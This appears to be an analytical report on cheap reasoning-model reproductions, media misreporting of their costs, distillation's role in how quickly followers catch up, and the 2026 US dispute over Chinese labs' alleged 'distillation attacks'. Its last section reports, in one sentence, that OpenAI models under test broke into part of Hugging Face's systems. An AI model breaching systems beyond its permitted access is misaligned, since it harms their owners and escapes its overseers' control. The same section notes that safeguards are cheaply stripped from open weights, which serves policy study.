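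4. **Evaluation**, including the tests of checkpoints that the team didn't release.
5. **Staff time**, in person-months if the team doesn't want to publish salaries.
6. **Everything the team got for free**, such as the base model, traces and training settings, with the original developer's cost where it is known.
7. **Two totals**, one for development and one for repeating the final run, with a list of the files that the second total assumes somebody can download.

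## How the figures were reported and repeated

In early 2025 nobody had a cost statement that complete. Reporters had a dollar figure and a comparison with a famous model, and both changed as the stories spread. Later stories described a result on one task as a copy of the whole model, gave the price of one run as the price of the project, and replaced "o1-preview" with "o1".

The table compares the authors' claims with four reports, from The Independent, Digital Trends (*Turns out, it's not that hard to do what OpenAI does*) and two newsletters, XYZ Labs (*Berkeley Researchers Replicate DeepSeek R1's Core Tech for Just $30*) and DeepLearning.AI (*Training a reasoning model for less than $450*).

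| Project | The authors' claim | The reported version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | On par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding tests | "matches the performance of leading proprietary models" | *Training a reasoning model for less than $450* |
| TinyZero | R1-Zero's method works on Countdown | Researchers "reproduced Deepseek's viral AI chatbot" | The Independent |
| TinyZero | Under $30 to train the model | "the entire project costing less than $30" | XYZ Labs |
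| s1 | Better than o1-preview at competition mathematics | "performs as well as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1" | Digital Trends |
| s1 | About $20 to rent the chips for the final run | "just $50 in cloud compute credits to build" | Digital Trends |

### From a number puzzle to a chatbot

Pan's thread referred to R1-Zero, but The Independent reported that his team claimed to have replicated R1, the finished model, and DeepSeek's chatbot, the app through which the public used R1. TinyZero replicated neither. The article did quote Pan's sentence, including the words "in the CountDown game". Further down, it corrected its own headline by reporting that testing the model on general reasoning would need far more computing power and cost much more than $30.

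Later accounts differed more from the thread. XYZ Labs correctly noted that the models seemed to learn specialized tricks rather than general problem-solving, but also listed "performance comparable to larger systems" among the achievements. It credited Berkeley in its first sentence but ended by calling the result "work from a Chinese AI research company". Human Progress then quoted that ending, including the mistake, and relied on a commentator, Brian Roemmele, for its account of what Pan had done.

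Human Progress also divided DeepSeek's $5 million by $30 and concluded that one DeepSeek model cost as much as 166,667 TinyZeros. But the $5 million was for pretraining V3, and TinyZero's team did no pretraining. The closest comparison is with R1-Zero's RL run, whose cost DeepSeek had not yet published. That run cost $202,000, as much as about 6,700 TinyZeros.

### The missing "preview"

On AIME 2024, s1 scored above o1-preview but clearly below o1, so any report that dropped the word "preview" from the comparison made it seem that s1 had caught up with o1.

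Several outlets changed "o1-preview" to "o1" when they reported how the models performed. TechSpot wrote that s1 "reportedly matches the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o1". SiliconANGLE named o1-preview in its headline but wrote further down that s1 could outperform "o-1 across some tasks". Campus Technology had made the same change to the claim about Sky-T1 in mid-January. OpenAI's confusing product names probably contributed to the error, since it happened separately for two projects and once within a single article.

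Digital Trends kept "preview" in the name o1-preview when comparing it with Sky-T1 but dropped it when writing about s1. It also reported that Open Deep Research, a tool from Hugging Face, would cost an estimated $20 and take less than 30 minutes to train. Those are almost certainly s1's numbers. According to the article, Hugging Face had spent 24 hours building a software framework around existing language models, which is different from training one.

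Many of the s1 stories traced back to TechCrunch, which SiliconANGLE, Windows Central and Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* all credited. The number of headlines with "$50" is therefore a poor guide to how many people had checked the figure.

### What the authors contributed

NovaSky's wording encouraged the exaggeration most. "Train your own O1 preview model within $450" implies that $450 buys a copy of OpenAI's product, but the recipe doesn't produce one. The team did, however, include the word "preview" and limit its claim to particular benchmarks.

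Pan put the price near the top of his thread, but he also named Countdown in his first sentence. Some of the confusion came from the word "reproduced", which researchers use for getting a method to work again, possibly at a much smaller scale. A newspaper reader would more likely think it meant that somebody had built an equivalent product.

The s1 team did the least to promote a price, since its paper doesn't give one. The team was less careful in describing performance. SiliconANGLE quoted the paper as saying that s1 "outperforms closed-source models like OpenAI's o1-preview". That sentence doesn't mention mathematics, so a reporter who quoted it accurately could still overstate the result.

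### Coverage that kept the context

Gizmodo put the most important qualification under its headline, where it said that copying existing models from their outputs is cheap but training new models "that push the boundaries" is probably still expensive. Drawing on TechCrunch, it explained how the distillation worked and concluded that s1 had "piggybacked" on Gemini's training and that the result did not suggest anyone could train such a model from scratch for $50. TechSpot made the same distinction and noted that training from scratch costs millions.

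Some outlets stated the limits even more briefly. Mindplex put "on a specific task" in its TinyZero headline. Silicon UK's *Researchers Deliver High-Performance AI Model For Under $50* reported that s1 beat a recent OpenAI model "on certain tasks" and named Alibaba's Qwen as the base model.

In BGR's *Researchers recreated DeepSeek's core technology for just $30*, "core technology" is a fairer description of what Pan's team repeated than "chatbot". The article reported Nathan Lambert's doubts about DeepSeek's $5 million but didn't question the $30 in the same way. For context, it compared the $15 and $0.55 per million tokens that OpenAI and DeepSeek charged users, but these are prices for running a model and have little to do with the cost of training one.

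Later articles still used the short versions of the figures. In July 2025, Quanta Magazine repeated Sky-T1's $450, but the article explained distillation, so readers learned where the model's ability came from. It also said that Sky-T1 had achieved results similar to those of "a much larger open-source model". That doesn't fit either of the main comparisons in NovaSky's announcement, because QwQ is the same size as Sky-T1 and o1-preview isn't open. In September, Scientific American introduced R1 as a model that DeepSeek had made "for $300,000", and mentioned the additional $6 million for V3 only later in the article.

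### What moved the market

US technology shares fell sharply on January 27, 2025. Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, an article for the legal and policy site Lawfare, that Nvidia's stock dropped 17% that day. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, written testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) put Nvidia's loss at $589 billion and the loss across US stocks at $1 trillion. He attributed the link between these losses and R1 to "some market watchers".

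s1 can't have contributed, because the paper came out four days later. Sky-T1 had been public for 17 days, so investors who found $450 alarming had had plenty of time to sell. The dates alone don't exclude TinyZero, which Pan announced on the Friday before the fall. But contemporary accounts point to DeepSeek. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the policy research organization, blamed the apparent drop in training costs and R1's low price for users. By January 26, according to Ball, DeepSeek's app was also the most downloaded on Apple's App Store.

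DeepSeek had already published the $5.6 million figure in December, a month before the sell-off, so the sell-off was probably caused more by the sudden attention than by new information about costs. Morgan Stanley reported that its industry sources were not changing their plans to buy GPUs.

The reproductions more likely benefited from DeepSeek's fame than added to the panic. The Independent, TechSpot and Silicon UK all introduced the cheap models by referring to DeepSeek. A month earlier, a national newspaper would probably not have covered a student project on a number puzzle.

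### The figures as arguments against big spending

The reproductions most clearly influenced commentary about Stargate, the $500 billion data-center project that OpenAI had announced with partners on January 21. Human Progress wrote that TinyZero's price made Stargate look "obsolete" ten days after its announcement. Digital Trends argued that the "mere existence" of models like s1 and Sky-T1 cast doubt on OpenAI's spending plan. The Independent wrote that TinyZero "once again raised questions" about how US technology giants fund their work. In support, it quoted a strategist who was talking about R1 and the falling cost of running models, not training them.

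There is no comparable evidence that the figures changed anyone's investment plans. Windows Central mentioned investors' doubts about Stargate in its story on s1, but attributed them to DeepSeek. A commenter on XYZ Labs who identified as an investor asked whether such research would make specialized business software cheap to develop.

Gizmodo opened with the broader claim that language models were becoming "a commodity tool" that people could build without billions in funding. Its later point about piggybacking undercuts the claim about funding. The article also reported that OpenAI's defenders said models were always going to become commodities and companies would compete on the products they built with them. More than 300 million people already used ChatGPT each week. Cheaper models might also increase demand for data centers, because more people would use them.

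In late January, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on "an o1-level reasoning model" but called the outside response "somewhat overblown, especially in narratives around cost". He argued that, as distillation improved, lowering costs and advancing capabilities were becoming separate problems, and that a company that could serve a model cheaply couldn't necessarily make a better one. OpenAI had an interest in defending its spending, and Chen was responding to DeepSeek's R1, not to the university projects. But his argument applies even better to s1 than to R1, because s1's reasoning training was all distillation.

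### The argument that reasoning would spread

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used s1 as evidence that AI would proliferate, but he had reached that conclusion before s1 existed. In the January 27 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 397* (Clark, 2025), he wrote that DeepSeek meant "AI proliferation is guaranteed", because anyone could now use R1 to generate reasoning data and train other models on it.

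Two weeks later, in *Import AI 399*, Clark (2025) cited two projects as confirmation. One was SYNTHETIC-1, a free set of 1.4 million reasoning examples that the startup Prime Intellect had made with R1. The other was s1, which led him to conclude that making a model that can reason is "surprisingly easy". He expected tens of thousands of experimental reasoning models in 2025.

Clark kept the qualifications that many reporters dropped. He wrote that the method works as long as a powerful model can supply the traces, that s1 doesn't approach o1 or R1, and that it was still unclear how much the traces' quality mattered. He based his argument on the 1,000 examples and seven GPU-hours, not the $50 figure.

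The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland, in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, made a similar argument from R1 and the small models DeepSeek had distilled from it. Many proposals for governing AI assume that the need for computing power will restrict the most advanced systems to a few developers. Hoogland thought "proliferation by default" was more likely. Commentators could reach this view from DeepSeek's releases alone, and s1 gave it further support.

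### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and some commentators took DeepSeek's low costs as proof that the policy was futile. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, disagreed. He also told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that somebody from Berkeley had announced a replication that same day. He didn't name it, but he said that several algorithms worked and a stronger base model helped, which matches Pan's thread. Brundage took the replication as a sign that simple RL was enough to produce reasoning, but didn't mention the $30 figure.

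In the same conversation, Brundage rejected an op-ed's claim that the export controls were irrelevant because DeepSeek had managed with relatively little computing power. He argued that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the United States could help its own companies by taking chips away from them. More chips, he said, would let DeepSeek run more experiments and serve more copies of its models. He worried that DeepSeek would become "the ultimate narrative talking point against export controls" and that companies like Nvidia would use it to get the rules relaxed.

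Ball also defended the export controls, arguing that they were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular test score, partly because of distillation. He said their purpose was to limit the computing power available to China for offering AI to millions of users. He also pointed out that the $5.5 million wasn't DeepSeek's full cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* called the view that the controls had become irrelevant shortsighted.

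The arguments at a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025 were again about the company's own models. In her opening statement, *Subcommittee on Research & Technology Hearing*, Haley Stevens (2025), the senior Democrat, said that Chinese developers had "distilled U.S. models" and were only months behind. Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, called export controls the main obstacle to China's catching up and argued that V3's cost was not far from the normal trend, in which the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about four each year. But his estimate that V3 cost a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier does not fit that trend well, since eight months of it would cut costs only by a factor of about 2.5.

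The $30 and $50 stories plausibly made people in Washington more willing to believe that chips no longer mattered, but these statements don't show that they did. The stories were also weak evidence for that belief, because Berkeley and Stanford could rent any chip they liked, unlike DeepSeek, which had worked under the restrictions.

Thierer was the most sceptical of the three about export controls, though he expected those on hardware to keep some role in the short term. To support the view that the controls couldn't hold China back completely, he quoted Ball, without naming him, as saying that policy "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers". In the next section of his piece, Ball argued that the controls were as relevant as ever.

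## What the cheap runs show about how easily reasoning ability spreads

Commentators who argued in 2025 about whether reasoning ability would spread often meant different things. Spreading could mean a developer copying an existing ability into a smaller model, a company with fewer chips than the leaders trying to stay only a few months behind them, or a newcomer trying to match the best models without learning from anyone else's. The university projects are strong evidence that copying is cheap, but they provide little evidence about the second case and almost none about the third.

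### Copying an ability into a smaller model

DeepSeek's distilled models are the best test of copying, because DeepSeek trained them all on the same 800,000 samples. Epoch AI lists scores for four of the six. The last row adds Alibaba's ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, which Muennighoff and colleagues tested for the s1 paper.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
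| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not distilled | 32 billion | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |

On the two mathematics tests, the smallest distilled model does about as well as an ordinary model with more than 20 times as many parameters. On GPQA, the science test, a distilled model needs 7 billion parameters to match the ordinary one, so the saving is less than fivefold. (The factor of 20 is generous, because Alibaba had specialized the smallest model for mathematics.)

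Epoch AI found the same pattern when it compared pretraining computation. Distillation from R1 reduced the computation needed several-fold on GPQA and by "multiple orders of magnitude" on MATH. This is probably because competition mathematics rewards a way of working, which reasoning traces show, while science questions also require facts. DeepSeek's samples came to about 4 billion tokens, far too few to replace trillions of tokens of pretraining.

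Epoch therefore looked for savings that hold across many subjects, and found less evidence of them. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of its improvements. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on other tests, especially of factual recall. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation gives several-fold savings overall, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

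(Epoch also states that DeepSeek's students learned from R1's full probabilities for each token. DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary SFT on written answers. That makes the result more relevant to outsiders, who usually see only a teacher's text.)

### Staying close to the leaders

Epoch AI's April 2026 article was mainly about whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies with less computing power can invent better methods, copy published or leaked ones, or train on the outputs of stronger models.

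Epoch didn't expect invention to favor the poorer companies, since testing ideas takes chips and richer companies can also pay researchers more. Followers can make progress by copying methods. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, using perhaps half the computation. But the leaders copy too, and a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs about three months for a training run. Distillation is therefore the clearest advantage for followers. If it reduces the computation they need by a factor of three to five, a tenfold gap in computing power effectively becomes a twofold or threefold gap.

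The measured lags fit that estimate. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

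Other tests show longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public tests may understate the lag because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. Epoch suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this.

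In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

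Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, is a good example of how a follower can nearly match an earlier model with less computation. It scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier, and the error ranges overlap. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. By the time K2.5 came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7.

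In July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". But when the British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking skills, they found them significantly below those of the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China said that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example was a Z.ai model that an American developer had judged comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview from five months earlier at building exploits. Five months is not much less than six, and Barry's measurement is slightly more. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the overall gap between the two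 countries may be widening.

All of these lags are measured against models that outsiders could test. Epoch points out that leading companies could withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers, which would also prevent followers from training on those models' outputs.

The price of using a given ability has fallen faster than the lag has. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

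| Closed model | Cost per task | Later open-weight model | Cost per task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, 4 months later | $6.12 | 2.5 times cheaper |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 5 months later | $0.28 | 45 times cheaper |

These are advertised prices. The cost of providing the models may have fallen less, because Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support, according to the House report. The comparison also leaves out tasks that only one of the two models could solve. On a long simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model from seven months earlier. Still, the trend extends beyond hacking tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

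### Reaching the frontier without a teacher

None of the cheap projects tested whether a newcomer can match the leading models without relying on anyone else's model. TinyZero came closest because it used no teacher model, but it started from Alibaba's pretrained model and learned to solve only one kind of puzzle.

Developing a frontier reasoning model remains expensive partly because of the base model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 20 times the computation of V3's pretraining, which would cost about $110 million at V3's price per operation. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 would come to about $800 million at the same price. The Grok 4 estimate is also speculative, but its order of magnitude is plausible. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also puts large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites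 a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. Final training runs also account for only a minority of these companies' spending on research computing.

RL is the other large expense. Epoch relays Nathan Lambert's argument that a model usually needs large-scale RL to reason well across many kinds of task. A student trained on traces of a teacher's successes doesn't learn from them how to recover from its own mistakes, which add up on a long task.

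Long tasks also make RL much more expensive. CNAS considers problems that take 10 million tokens to solve. DeepSeek generated 512 attempts for each training step of R1-Zero. The same number of attempts at these longer problems would contain about 5 billion tokens, so a single step out of thousands would generate more tokens than the entire set of samples DeepSeek used to distill R1.

Distillation can make this stage cheaper. CNAS notes that a model trained on good traces can solve more of the problems when RL begins, so it learns from harder ones. But a company that distills still needs a teacher model, which can't supply traces for problems that no existing model can solve.

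The history of R1 is the best argument that reasoning ability spreads easily. DeepSeek matched o1 within months of its release, apparently without much help from OpenAI's reasoning traces. Epoch has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Knowing that something is possible evidently saves a lot of time. But both companies already had a strong base model, thousands of chips and experienced staff.

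### From Google's terms to a national security dispute

The s1 team faced few consequences for using Gemini's traces, although Google's terms prohibited building competing models. A year later, American companies described the same technique as an attack when Chinese competitors used it.

According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote to members of the House select committee on China in February 2026, describing evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill" American models. On February 23, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said DeepSeek had sought written-out reasoning and grades for use in RL, while the other two had concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

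Lambert estimated, according to CNAS, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Dividing his estimate in proportion to the number of exchanges gives the following comparison with the distillation projects of 2025:

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000, chosen from 59,029 | 4.7 million |
| R1's distilled models | R1 | 800,000 | About 4 billion |
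| DeepSeek, alleged | Claude | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, alleged | Claude | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax, alleged | Claude | Over 13 million | 120 to 325 billion |

The three companies' exchanges outnumber s1's training examples by 16,000 to 1, but DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its total is only about two and a half times the number of questions the s1 team sent to Gemini. By CNAS's own figures, a third of the extracted tokens would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's SFT data, though CNAS claims that even a third would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". By the same figures, DeepSeek's actual share would be smaller than R1's SFT data.

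None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out. DeepSeek's earlier denial to Nature's referees concerned OpenAI's models, not Claude.

The US government took up the accusation on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the memorandum accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American models. It named no companies but promised that the administration would work with American developers to identify such activity. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*, which relays a report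 by Ars Technica.

A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress provided the money. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

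Critics of the bill object more to its definitions than to its aim. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (roughly, "US bill against AI model theft raises fears for innovation"), reported concerns that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the offense to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protect open-source and safety research. These changes seem reasonable, because distillation is a standard research method and a sanctions list that relied on the accusers' own evidence would be hard to contest.

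The dispute has since grown. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Members of Congress introduced two further bills. One would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks. The other, described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), would have the government write guidance on them. As of October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese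 Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### How much distillation explains

The evidence better supports Just Security's claim that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" than the House report's stronger finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

CNAS gives several reasons to think distillation matters. Some Chinese researchers have said their industry relies on it, and China has fewer companies than the United States that sell expert-written training data. CNAS also argues that capable firms in a highly competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by using distillation if it didn't help them.

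That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because distillation is cheap. MiniMax's share would have cost $2 million to $5 million at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output price of $15 per million tokens. That is 1% to 3% of the $141 million the company spent on research computing in about a year, and a company might well risk that much for a modest improvement.

CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' training data nor the extracted answers. Test scores are also ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easier to copy, or that they worked hardest on the skills that customers pay for.

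Epoch AI is more doubtful that distillation explains how followers keep up. It accepts Lambert's view that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but thinks the company would still have to build practice tasks and run its own RL. Epoch also mentions analyses of the words models overuse, which could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. It is unsure how much weight to give these analyses.

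Given the disclosed volumes, a substantial effect is plausible for MiniMax and perhaps Moonshot. For DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges could have helped with particular skills but can't account for much of a model's general ability. CNAS thinks the true volumes are probably far larger, since companies can report only what they detect. If so, the case against DeepSeek could be stronger than the public evidence shows.

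### Rules based on training computation

Some AI rules apply only to models that took a lot of computation to train. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Cheap copying weakens such rules, because a model trained on a large model's outputs can acquire part of its ability without a large training run.

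s1's run took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, two million times below the EU's threshold. Counting the base model and the teacher as well wouldn't necessarily change the outcome. Qwen2.5-32B took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, so the model that DeepSeek distilled from one into the other would still fall below 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 also falls below it, although it scored within two points of GPT-5, which Epoch's estimate puts well above. Lowering the threshold would catch K2.5, but no practical threshold would catch a run like s1's without covering thousands of harmless student projects.

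The case for keeping these rules is that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so a regulator who examines those models learns what smaller ones may be able to do some months later. Smaller distilled models also have a narrower range of abilities, so a small copy of a dangerous model isn't necessarily as dangerous. On this view, a threshold gives early warning, and rules for the copies have to be based on tests of what they can do. That seems right, though someone still has to pay for the tests and decide which of many small models to examine.

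Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, partly because extraction on this scale "requires access to advanced chips". That is doubtful for the training itself, since one pass over 100 billion tokens for a model the size of MiniMax-M1 would take about 2.8 × 10²² operations, or around $45,000 at V3's price per operation. CNAS argues nearly the opposite, that distillation spares Chinese companies' scarce chips because American computers generate the data. Chips still limit pretraining, large-scale RL and the number of customers a company can serve, so the controls can slow a follower without preventing it from copying particular skills.

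### Safeguards once weights or traces are public

Anthropic's main safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student learns from the answers it sees, and traces about mathematics or programming contain few refusals of dangerous requests. The same is true of legal distillation. A developer can add new safeguards to the student, but has to choose to do so.

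Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model that people can download. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options, and that training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. The House report puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars in computing, about what Berkeley's DeepScaleR run cost. Reasoning traces are also impossible to withdraw once others have downloaded them, although a set of traces conveys only the skills it covers.

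Hiding closed models' reasoning traces slows copying, and many American developers do it. But it keeps outside researchers from studying how the models reason, and it doesn't affect open teacher models such as R1. CNAS itself notes that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability, others can freely distill it from that developer's model.

AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, independence from a provider's changes and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open weights also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into part of its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics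 in a week and a hospital cannot. In a study listed by Epoch AI that supports his concern, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

For ordinary reasoning models, such as those that solve AIME problems, the benefits of openness clearly seem to outweigh the risks. The benefits and risks are much more closely balanced for models with advanced hacking skills. AISI treats the lag of 4 to 7 months as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the framework did not yet appear to cover open models.
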